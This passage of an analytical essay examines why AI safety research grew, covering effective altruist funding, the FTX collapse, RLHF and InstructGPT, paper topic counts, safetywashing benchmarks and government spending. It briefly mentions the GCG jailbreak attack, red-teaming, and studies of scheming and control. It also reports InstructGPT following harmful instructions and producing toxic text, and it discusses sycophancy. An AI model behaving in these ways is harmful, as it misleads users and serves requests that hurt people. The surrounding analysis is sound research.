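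Anthropic has tried to keep its distance from the movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and her brother has also said that he isn't a member. Critics can still fairly mention the marriage and the early money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, since the denials are only about what the Amodeis call themselves.

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, replied that the memo exaggerated his importance and attacked people with irrelevant smears. According to Singer, its title called it an "opposition research" file. He said he had never been an AI doomer and had often criticised the attention some effective altruists give to extinction. He noted that in the 2024 EA Survey, 61% wanted the movement's resources to go to present suffering and 35% to long-term causes. Singer suggests that the administration may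 have had another reason to attack Anthropic, which had refused in February to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but doesn't run it, made a similar defence. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, and that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. His point about funding was fair for the past but may not hold for 2026, because Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety was growing fast. Others in the movement told AFP that it has no leader and no single view. A movement without a leader can still follow a dominant funder, so this reply answers the charge of a central plan better than the complaint about concentrated money.

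The method that critics use to find a plot among effective altruists would also find one among the critics. Several officials attacked the same obscure movement in similar words within about ten days, a memo was circulating in the White House, and Sacks had recently started his own political fundraising group. A simpler explanation is that people with similar views and interests were responding to the same news. Ya Libnan reports that Trump invited Amodei to a private dinner within days of the memo's exposure, which would be odd behaviour for the head of a disciplined campaign.

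The publicity didn't achieve much at first. Forlini observed on 23 September that feeling against AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its attacks. One week is too short for a firm conclusion, but the White House has a far larger audience than any safety group. Its early failure to sway the public should make us doubt that a few foundations could easily have done so.

### Industry's own money

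Defenders of the field often reply that technology companies spend heavily on politics too. Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the industry back super PACs, American political groups that can raise unlimited sums, to keep regulation light. Axios (2026), citing the New York Times, reported in September that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were the largest donors to the midterm elections. Company money also funds the other side. The Review traces most of the Jobs and Democracy PAC's funding to Public First, a group funded mainly by Anthropic.

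The comparison shows that people afraid of AI aren't the only ones who try to buy influence over it. It also makes public opinion harder to explain by money alone, because rich people were paying for both messages. It doesn't answer Stretton's objection, since a conflict of interest on one side doesn't excuse one on the other. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money on both sides had polarised the field and distracted policymakers from AI's effects on civil rights.

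David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a more practical complaint to Politico. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", and compared Horizon to a foundation that placed foreign policy experts in congressional offices on behalf of a pro-Israel lobby. Congress could require every fellow and funder to make such disclosures without first deciding whether AI is dangerous.

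## November 2022: the FTX collapse and ChatGPT as a natural experiment

Critics say rich donors created the AI safety field, while its defenders say the donors took up a concern that already existed. Both claims depend on what would have happened without the money. The field did lose one large donor on 11 November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later.

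If money drove the field's growth, AI safety should have shrunk after the bankruptcy, or at least grown more slowly, with the worst damage among people who depended on grants. If AI progress drove it, growth should have sped up after ChatGPT, even among people whom no safety donor had ever funded. Staff and papers both rose, as the growth figures show. But the two events happened almost at once and pushed growth in opposite directions, so November 2022 was not a clean natural experiment. The rise shows that the field could grow without FTX's money while AI was advancing, but not how much more it would have grown with that money.

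### How much money disappeared

According to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022), Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he had gone into finance only because of "earning to give", the effective altruist idea that people should take well-paid jobs to donate more. One estimate had put his fortune at over $22 billion. According to an article reprinted in Deccan Herald, he told *The New York Times* a month before the collapse that he would give most of it to effective altruist causes within 10 to 20 years.

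Bankman-Fried's main channel for funding AI safety was the FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). Kahn reports that the total had reached $160 million by 1 September. Gamboa (2022), writing for the Associated Press, puts the combined figure for the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits at $190 million.

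Of the $132 million, about $20 million went to AI in 76 grants, less than went to pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million). By August the fund had granted about $32 million for AI safety, according to an estimate based on its own database. That was roughly a fifth of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2022.

People had been expecting far more money. If Bankman-Fried had given away $22 billion evenly over 10 to 20 years, he would have spent $1.1 to $2.2 billion a year. If AI had kept its 15% share from June, it would have received $165 to $330 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) also says longtermist causes lost several hundred million dollars a year relative to expectations a year earlier, though it presents its observations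 as "hot takes" rather than a systematic analysis.

Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions from his customers, and much of the money the field expected was never his to give. The field lost a modest flow of actual grants and the prospect of far more. People who had left a job or started a doctorate in expectation of that funding were worse off than the $32 million suggests.

Accounts of the collapse often include a much larger figure. According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, *The New York Times* counted more than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic accounted for $500 million of this, which leaves about $30 million for the other organisations, close to the estimate from the fund's database.

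FTX spent the $500 million on Anthropic shares rather than giving it as a grant, so Anthropic kept the cash after the bankruptcy and the FTX estate held the shares. The estate sold them to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay FTX's creditors. About 94% of the AI money in the newspaper's count therefore stayed with its recipient. People who regard Anthropic mainly as a safety organisation could say that Bankman-Fried's largest contribution to the field survived the collapse, while those who regard it mainly as an AI company would exclude it from the count.

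### Broken promises and clawbacks

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, according to Fortune (2022), and apologised for the many committed grants they expected the fund to be unable to honour. Nobody has published a total for these grants. Reuters counted more than $13 million in announced grants to university projects, including grants of over $100,000 each to at least 20 researchers, but its count doesn't show whether the money was paid.

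Korbinian Kettnaker was one of the grantees whose money never arrived. He had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, after winning a $158,000 grant for his fees and living costs, but the fund had not paid him when FTX collapsed. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, and he left on 1 February. His case fits the money explanation, since he had a subject and a place at Cambridge but had to stop without funding.

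People whom the fund had already paid might have to return the money. American bankruptcy law can force recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, which here meant since mid-August. In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received such payments to return them by the end of the month, though it didn't mention the Future Fund by name. A lawyer told Reuters that about a dozen people with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, but FTX had two years from the bankruptcy to bring a claim. The threat probably stalled some projects that still had money, because few people would hire an assistant with funds that a court might take back.

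### Those who lived on grants

The Future Fund was unusually good at reaching individuals and small projects. It gave more than 100 outsiders budgets for making grants, and they made 60 of its first 76 AI grants. Those 60 averaged under $200,000, and two thirds of the grants outsiders made across all fields were below $50,000. The collapse therefore did slight harm to many people and affected very few large institutions.

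The obvious place for those people to turn was the Long-Term Future Fund, which has no connection with FTX despite the similar name and makes small grants to researchers, many of them independent. But in August 2023 it was short of money too. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) gives the calculation for the next six months.

- The fund wanted to give $1 million a month and needed $200,000 for running costs, or $6.2 million in all.
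- It expected $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had promised $2 for each of their dollars, which made $2.1 million.
- That left a gap of $4.1 million, about two thirds of what it wanted to spend.

The target of $1 million a month was reasonable, because the fund had paid out $12 million in 2022. In 2023 it gave about $6.7 million. The two figures may not count grants in quite the same way, but that probably doesn't explain a 44% fall. The main funder of independent researchers therefore gave less in the year that AI became famous, which is strong evidence that ChatGPT's release did not bring in the money for their work.

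FTX was only part of the cause. Linch and calebp blamed the crash, the funding gaps it left at other organisations competing for the same donors, and a poor year for technology shares and cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of the fund's income in 2022. It then replaced its fixed grants with the matching offer, partly because both sides wanted the fund to be more independent.

A funding gap can also widen because more good applications arrive, even if income stays the same. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, attributed some of the shortage to the many people who had just been through the MATS fellowship and wanted to continue their research. To that extent, the gap was a sign of growth. The gap shrank quickly once the managers published it. By 13 September donors had given $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the matching money, and Linch no longer thought the fund was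 very short of money for the next six months.

Other evidence from 2023 has the same ambiguity. Two new grant programmes, Lightspeed Grants and the Nonlinear Network, received about 600 and 500 applications for small amounts of money. Some applicants may have been newcomers alarmed by ChatGPT, and others may have lost an FTX grant and been applying everywhere.

In July 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote, in a post that Skoglund and Jona quote, that grantmakers had complained for years about a shortage of good projects, but that this had reversed in the past month or two. The reversal came about eight months after FTX's bankruptcy. Grants that FTX had already paid would have taken time to run out, which could explain the delay, but so could a rising number of applicants.

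If Wentworth was right about the earlier years, the bankruptcy is a weak test of what money can do. In 2022 donors had more money than projects they wanted to fund, so losing one donor mattered less than it would have in, say, 2010, when Yudkowsky's institute was looking for $125,000. Grants matter most when funders are turning away good applicants, which happened more often by mid-2023.

### Those with another employer

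University researchers who worked on safety mostly kept their salaries in November 2022, because their universities and governments paid them. They were still partly exposed, since the Future Fund had given Cornell $1.5 million for alignment research and some academic centres relied on Open Philanthropy, but a professor who loses a grant still has a job and students. The jump in safety papers in 2024 came largely from university researchers.

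Safety teams at AI companies had even less to fear from FTX's collapse. In September 2023, ten months after FTX went bankrupt, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, eight times what FTX had put in. Amazon was investing in chatbots that might earn a great deal, and only a small part of the money would have gone to safety research. Still, Anthropic's safety researchers depended on AI being valuable, and ChatGPT had just made that much easier to believe.

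Governments had never depended on Bankman-Fried's money, and Britain's new AI taskforce alone had several times what the Future Fund had given to AI safety.

Philanthropists responded to ChatGPT more slowly than companies and governments did. Skoglund and Jona reported in October 2023 that a thinly traded prediction market gave a 45% chance of a new donor giving at least $50 million to longtermist causes by the end of 2024. Longview, which advises donors, very roughly expected an extra $20 to $100 million for AI safety that year. But Manifund observed that few large new donors had arrived even by mid-2026. AI's visible progress did not quickly bring a replacement for Bankman-Fried, so people who depended on donors gained less from it than people with other employers.

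### A difference-in-differences comparison

Economists often study an event like the bankruptcy by comparing a group that it hit with a group that it missed, before and after. They call this difference-in-differences. The estimated effect is

(change in the exposed group) − (change in the unexposed group).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 100 independent safety researchers and 100 university ones in 2022, and that by 2024 there were 110 and 150. ChatGPT affected both groups, but the bankruptcy mainly affected the independent researchers. The estimated effect of the bankruptcy is (110 − 100) − (150 − 100) = −40, so there were about 40 fewer independent researchers than there would have been without it, even though their number rose. The growth of AI safety after 2022 therefore can't show that money was unimportant.

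The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the bankruptcy. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. For AI safety, the nearest available figures cover new technical safety organisations, which mostly need donors, and papers at the leading machine learning conferences, which mostly don't. These two groups were not following similar trends before the bankruptcy.

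| | 2019–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technical organisations | 3 | 23 | 25 |
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 35 | 79 | 471 |

New organisations and papers were already growing at different rates before FTX went bankrupt, so subtracting one change from the other would not clearly measure the effect of losing a donor. Between the first two periods, the number of new organisations rose almost eightfold and papers only 2.3-fold. After 2022, the number of new organisations hardly changed while papers rose sixfold. This looks like the effect of lost funding, but the founding boom of 2021 and 2022 may have been levelling off anyway, and FTX money may have contributed to that boom.

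A proper comparison would need figures that nobody has published.

| Group | Exposure to the bankruptcy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | High, since many had no employer | How many there were each year, and how many lost an FTX grant |
| Small nonprofits | High for some, low for others | Yearly staff, and the share of income that FTX had paid or promised |
| University groups | Low, with exceptions such as Cornell | How many people worked on safety each year, and who paid them |
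| Company teams | Very low | Yearly safety staff, for which there are only outsiders' estimates |
| Government institutes | None | An earlier trend, because the institutes did not exist before 2023 |

A better comparison is between two groups of the Future Fund's own AI grantees: those who received their money in the spring of 2022 and those who were still waiting when the fund collapsed. The same fund chose both groups, so they should be far more alike than an independent researcher and a professor, and both experienced the release of ChatGPT. If many fewer of the unpaid grantees were working on AI safety three years later, the grants determined who stayed in the field. If the shares were about equal, the fund had mostly picked people who would have stayed anyway. Copies of the fund's grant lists survive, so a researcher could still make this comparison, but would have to get the payment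 dates from the grantees or the estate.

### What else changed

Other donors replaced part of the lost funding. Days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn donates, expected to raise its giving from about $18 million in 2022 to between $30 million and $42 million in 2023. That increase would equal at least a third of the $32 million that the Future Fund had given to AI safety. Skoglund and Jona also counted five new grantmakers in 2023. Four of them planned to give a combined $8.5 to $9.7 million, though it was unclear how much of this was additional money.

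These rescues make the comparison harder to interpret. They make the bankruptcy look less harmful than it would have been if nobody had stepped in. They may also have hurt groups that had never taken money from FTX, because donors who rescued one project had less to give to others. Linch and calebp thought this had happened to the Long-Term Future Fund.

Between 2022 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's recorded AI safety grants fell by more than twice what Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had contributed in total, though multi-year grants make comparisons between single years rough. Skoglund and Jona doubted an estimate that the major effective altruist funders would spend about 30% less on AI safety in 2023, because it seemed to underestimate Open Philanthropy, but they agreed that spending would probably fall. Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but only one grantmaker working mainly on technical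 safety, so good applicants could still be left waiting.

Several other events followed ChatGPT within six months. GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause came in March 2023, and Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement came in May. GPT-4 was also capability progress, so grouping it with ChatGPT does little harm to the capability explanation. The letter and the statement are harder to assign to one cause. They were arguments from famous people, published by nonprofits that relied on donors, and they reached an audience that ChatGPT had made ready to listen.

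The bankruptcy also stopped only Bankman-Fried's future giving, while his past grants continued to affect the field. The Future Fund had given $490,000 to a programme that taught machine learning safety to students, and $250,000 to AI Impacts for its survey of AI researchers. Anyone who trained on FTX money in the summer of 2022 and found a job in 2023 counts towards the field's growth after the collapse, even though FTX money contributed to that growth.

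The collapse also damaged the reputation of effective altruism, which the ideas explanation treats as the field's main channel of recruitment, and this might have discouraged people from joining. Bankman-Fried had been the movement's best-known convert. Moskovitz, whose foundation had close ties to the movement, wrote that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient rationalisation for it, and that "Either is bad." William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement and an adviser to the fund, wrote of his rage at Bankman-Fried and of his shame if goodwill towards his ideas had helped to hide a fraud. If the field's growth had depended on effective altruism's reputation, it should have slowed. Instead people joined in larger numbers, either because they didn't connect the movement with AI safety or because ChatGPT impressed them more than the scandal did.

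The field kept growing without Bankman-Fried, most strongly among people who had never needed his money, so its growth didn't depend on him. The Long-Term Future Fund's shrinking grants and Kettnaker's lost doctorate are evidence that a lack of money still limited what some people could do, and nobody knows how many researchers the field lost this way. Bankman-Fried had also been an important donor for less than nine months. Coefficient Giving has been giving for a decade and supplies a far larger share of the money, so the field's growth after FTX collapsed is weak evidence that it could cope with losing Moskovitz and Tuna.

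## What the research is about, and who wanted it

Universities and AI companies paid most of the people who wrote the new safety papers, so FTX's bankruptcy barely affected them. Money could therefore explain the field's growth even if donors hardly mattered. Companies wanted to sell chatbots, few customers will pay for a chatbot that ignores instructions or insults them, and the work of fixing this is called alignment. If product needs drove the growth, safety research should deal mostly with problems that keep customers from paying for a model.

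### From video games to InstructGPT

The best evidence for this view is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. It began a long way from any product. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs on tasks whose goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and nobody has a formula for a good backflip. Their method ran three processes at once:

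1. A program played an Atari game or moved a simulated robot, and changed its behaviour to earn more reward from a second program, the reward model.
2. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one.
3. The reward model adjusted its scores to fit the people's choices.

If the reward model gives one clip a total score of A and the other a total of B, it predicts that a person will choose the first with probability

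eᴬ ÷ (eᴬ + eᴮ).

If two clips score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses the first is 73%. If people keep choosing the second, training adjusts the scores until the prediction fits their choices. Chess ratings similarly turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

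Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The six researchers cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the worry that machines would pursue goals that differ from ours as one reason for the work. They also expected that removing the need to write a reward function would greatly widen the uses of reinforcement learning. Some worked at DeepMind and the others at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with no products to sell. One of the six, Dario Amodei, had doubted on the 2011 phone call that there was a danger to prevent.

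Five years later OpenAI had customers. They paid to use GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of web pages and so often continued a request instead of answering it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changed this in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
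2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answered more prompts, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model was better at doing what the user had asked, though it can't have known more than the large one. When OpenAI gave the large model the same training, people preferred its answers to the original's 85% of the time.

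These preferences came from contractors whom OpenAI hired and instructed, and most of the prompts came from its customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were "implicitly aligning to what customers think is valuable". InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, but it was no less biased. It also usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When asked to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

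The reinforcement learning stage for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending more on alignment was a better use of money than building a larger model. They also worried that companies might not adopt an alignment method if it made a model much less capable, a loss they called the alignment tax. RLHF had lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard tests, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing in more of the original next-word training.

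Later that year OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT. Worry about superhuman machines had therefore helped to produce both the company and the technique behind ChatGPT.

### How developers train models now

Newer methods have mostly replaced the form of RLHF that InstructGPT used. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several of them. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Another method needs only a judgment of whether a single answer was good. Companies also have AI models do much of the judging by comparing answers with written principles, and they use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as code that must pass a test. They publish few details of how they combine these methods.

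Some researchers now intervene before any of this later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns language. The method needs no new algorithm and reduces general ability only slightly, which the paper presents as an advantage because developers are more likely to adopt such techniques. Ouyang and colleagues had made the same point four years earlier. If they are right, companies may leave a correct safety idea unused because it makes the product worse.

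### Would companies have invented RLHF anyway?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited work on learning from human judgement dating back to 2011, and their way of asking people for comparisons closely followed a 2012 paper. Between 2016 and 2019, other researchers used human feedback to improve translation and dialogue programs. A company selling a chatbot would probably have combined these methods eventually.

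A rival way to get models to follow instructions was to train them on large collections of public language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two such collections, then compared both results and InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 that had been through only the first step of their own method. Raters preferred InstructGPT to that baseline 73% of the time, and the rival versions 27% and 30% of the time. So the safety researchers may have saved the industry some years. That supports the ideas explanation in an odd way, because companies adopted the idea for its commercial benefits and didn't need to share the worry behind it.

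### What the papers are about

RLHF is one method, and the thousands of later papers are a better test. Silva sorted the 2,182 safety papers in the ten-conference study by main topic. Three topics account for 72% of them: interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398). Another four account for only 28 papers:

- scheming and deception, where a model hides its aims (14);
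- tests for dangerous capabilities (11);
- control, which means limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model could do (2);
- biological risk (1).

Silva concludes that the catastrophes in the field's public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

The figure of 28 undercounts such work because the study left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Developers usually publish their tests for dangerous capabilities in the reports that accompany new models. The forum project on three conferences, which ran into 2026 and used slightly different categories, put 101 of 2,328 papers, still only about 4%, under the same four topics.

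A paper's topic doesn't show why its author wrote it, either. Abstracts don't help much, since 37% of the safety abstracts in Silva's study name no harm.

On a generous count, the research a chatbot company would pay for might include alignment training, red-teaming, robustness to attack and safeguards, which together make up 1,071 papers, or 49%. Interpretability makes up another 35%, but its commercial value is much less obvious. Judging by topic, product needs could explain about half of the research.

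Growth within the field fits the commercial explanation better. Silva reports each group of topics as a share of the year's safety papers, and converting those shares to numbers of papers gives roughly the following.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding models | 19 | 417 |
| Attacking, defending, constraining and testing models | 6 | 770 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |

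Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it would mean for a machine to have goals and pursue them reliably. Of these topics, it is the closest to what Yudkowsky's institute used to do. Its share of papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the other topics grew, while its own number of papers hardly changed. Work on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models accounted for about three fifths of the increase, and language models became commercial products in the same years.

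A broader definition of safety would make more of the field look like engineering that firms have always wanted. Roytburg and Miller classified 1,882 papers as safety research. Under Silva's labels, only 27% of those papers counted as safety, and most of the rest counted as reliability or general machine learning.

### What companies publish

If companies wanted safety research for their products, their own papers should reflect it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. Of the 9,439 papers on generative AI it covered, from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178 were on safety and reliability. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Other researchers also cited the companies' work far more. Anthropic,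 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety than any of the universities, even though the data seem to have missed the InstructGPT paper and its 13,000 citations.

Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on bias came almost entirely from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on problems that arise once a product is in use, such as medical and financial advice, misinformation, copyright and hallucination (when a model makes things up). Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of these. Just four papers in the collection covered content moderation and filtering, which chatbot companies rely on every day.

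This doesn't fit the commercial explanation well, because a firm that wanted usable products above all should care about bad medical advice. The exception is accuracy, where companies published almost as many papers as universities (24 to 28) despite publishing fewer than half as many overall. But a company that finds its chatbot giving dangerous advice has good reasons to fix it quietly, and that work wouldn't appear in published papers. Company publishing also seems to have declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

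Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on "x-risk" ideology, the belief that the main danger comes from the model itself rather than from how people use it. Their data can't separate the two, since both would lead a company to study the model in the laboratory. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together had authors on at most about a tenth of the conference papers in the forum project, so any larger influence must have been indirect, through the jobs they offered and the models and methods they gave others to study.

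### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) accused their own field of passing off ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. Several of them, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

They tested the benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure progress. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and calculated the single weighted average that best captured the differences between models. This average accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by this capability score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models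 tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions on long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
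| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that breaks a model's safeguards | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −67% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

For comparison, the general tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks, including the alignment ones, were closely tied to capability, so a company could improve its score on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues mention the argument that alignment has turned into "business alignment", which means fitting models to customers' tastes in code and summaries. They list it among verbal arguments they consider unreliable, but their measurements give it some support.

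They suggest three ways that safetywashing happens. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe capability work as safety to please grantmakers. The last would mean that donors funded some relabelling as well as some research. They give no figures for how often each happens.

Ren and colleagues' method has limits as evidence about the field's history. They counted benchmarks, and half the benchmarks needn't mean half the papers. A skill that improves with scale can also be worth having, even if it needs no specialists. Developers who can afford to build the most capable models may also spend more on alignment training, which would produce a correlation between capability and alignment scores even if that training worked. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing models without such training,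 and found that the MT-Bench correlation was weaker but still 64%.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) later complicated the result in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Its correlation with general knowledge depended on how the same answers were scored. It was 0.71 when the score gave equal credit for spotting safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when the score counted safe records alone. The second correlation had been 0.85 in the first nine models, which shows that correlations from a small group can be unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18 models for refusing harmful tasks and last for recognising safe records, so a company could report whichever score made its model look better.

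Wang and colleagues also found evidence that safety scores can measure more than general knowledge. After they controlled for it, models that refused harmful tasks on one benchmark still tended to resist jailbreaks on a separate test (a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models). *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes another check, changing a model's personality. If the model's safety score changes but its general knowledge doesn't, the benchmark is probably measuring more than ability.

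*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same safety concept agreed less than those meant to measure the same capability. Two groups can therefore both report progress on the same safety concept while measuring quite different things. This doesn't necessarily make the safety benchmarks bad, since a concept such as harmlessness may have several parts.

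### Security start-ups and the Superalignment team

The GCG result in the table helps explain why a security market exists. Larger models were no better at resisting such attacks, so a firm that connects a chatbot to its customer records has to buy protection instead of waiting for a better model. Start-ups formed to sell this protection, and older security companies then bought them. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI.

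Some of this business came directly out of safety research. Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson were among the researchers who published the GCG attack in 2023, and they later founded Gray Swan, which sells testing and defences. But the attack also resembles older methods for fooling image classifiers, which computer scientists developed for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Computer security probably influenced red-teaming as much as worries about extinction did.

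Customers in this market mostly worry about hackers and embarrassing answers. Protection against an AI that might one day escape human control is a public good, so no single firm has much reason to buy it.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to work out how to align machines much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, who had worked on both the 2017 RLHF paper and InstructGPT. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

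OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, the best-known company effort on long-term risk, ten months after announcing it, even though the company's revenue was growing fast. Safety's share of papers nearly tripled that year, so the field as a whole didn't depend on the team. Some private money still went to the subject. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar research, and Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion within months without a product. Its investors presumably hoped to own part of a very powerful AI, and may not have been paying for safety as such.

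### A different field or a successful one

One interpretation is that commercial interests produced a new field, which took the name of an older one. Theoretical work did not grow, while papers on attacking and constraining language models multiplied. Many abstracts mention no harm, and about half the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested mainly track capability. If this interpretation is right, the number of safety papers is weak evidence of how many people were persuaded that AI might be catastrophic.

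The other interpretation is that safety researchers' ideas turned out to be useful. Researchers at two laboratories developed RLHF before there were chatbots to improve, and they stated their safety concerns at the time. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues still described it as a building block for aligning superhuman systems. On this view, RLHF is still safety research even though companies make money from it.

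RLHF fits the second interpretation well, and much of red-teaming fits the first. Interpretability, the largest topic, fits neither very neatly because it grew enormously without an obvious customer. Its growth suggests curiosity or worry more than commerce. Commerce also can't explain why new safety organisations multiplied in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots were a large business.

Companies seem to have influenced safety research most by choosing which ideas to adopt. They took up those that cost little and improved their products, and students and professors followed with papers on the same subjects. Work on control, scheming and the theory of agents had no such commercial demand, and in 2025 it probably still depended on donors, a few companies that believed it mattered and, increasingly, governments.

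## Why governments began to pay

Companies pay for safety work that improves their products, but governments lack that commercial motive, and before 2023 they spent almost nothing on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2023 Britain set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce, and by the end of the year Britain and the United States had both announced AI safety institutes.

Official documents give the date, amount and stated reason for most of these decisions. The dates are the most reliable, because ministers usually choose popular reasons to give in public.

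### Who paid, how much and why

| Announced | Programme | Sum | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | National Science Foundation, safe machine learning (US) | $20m over two years, a quarter from Open Philanthropy | To build learning systems whose safety researchers can establish |
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce (UK) | £100m | Growth, home-grown capability, better public services, safe and reliable AI |
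| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute (US) | $10m a year from fiscal 2024 | To lead work on AI safety and trust, including tests of advanced models |
| January 2024 | AI Office (EU) | More than 140 planned staff | To enforce the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models |
| 2024 | Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59m | To give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do |
| April 2024 | AI Safety Institute (Canada) | C$50m over five years | Safe development and use of AI |
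| June 2025 | AI Security Institute (UK) | £240m over four years | To understand advanced AI and reduce its risks |
| July 2025 | Alignment Project (UK) | £15m at launch | To keep advanced AI under human control |
| October 2026 | AI Security Institute (UK) | £120m extra | Growing risks as AI becomes more capable |

The sums aren't strictly comparable, since some cover one year and others cover five. The Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers, also received support from companies, charities and the Canadian government.

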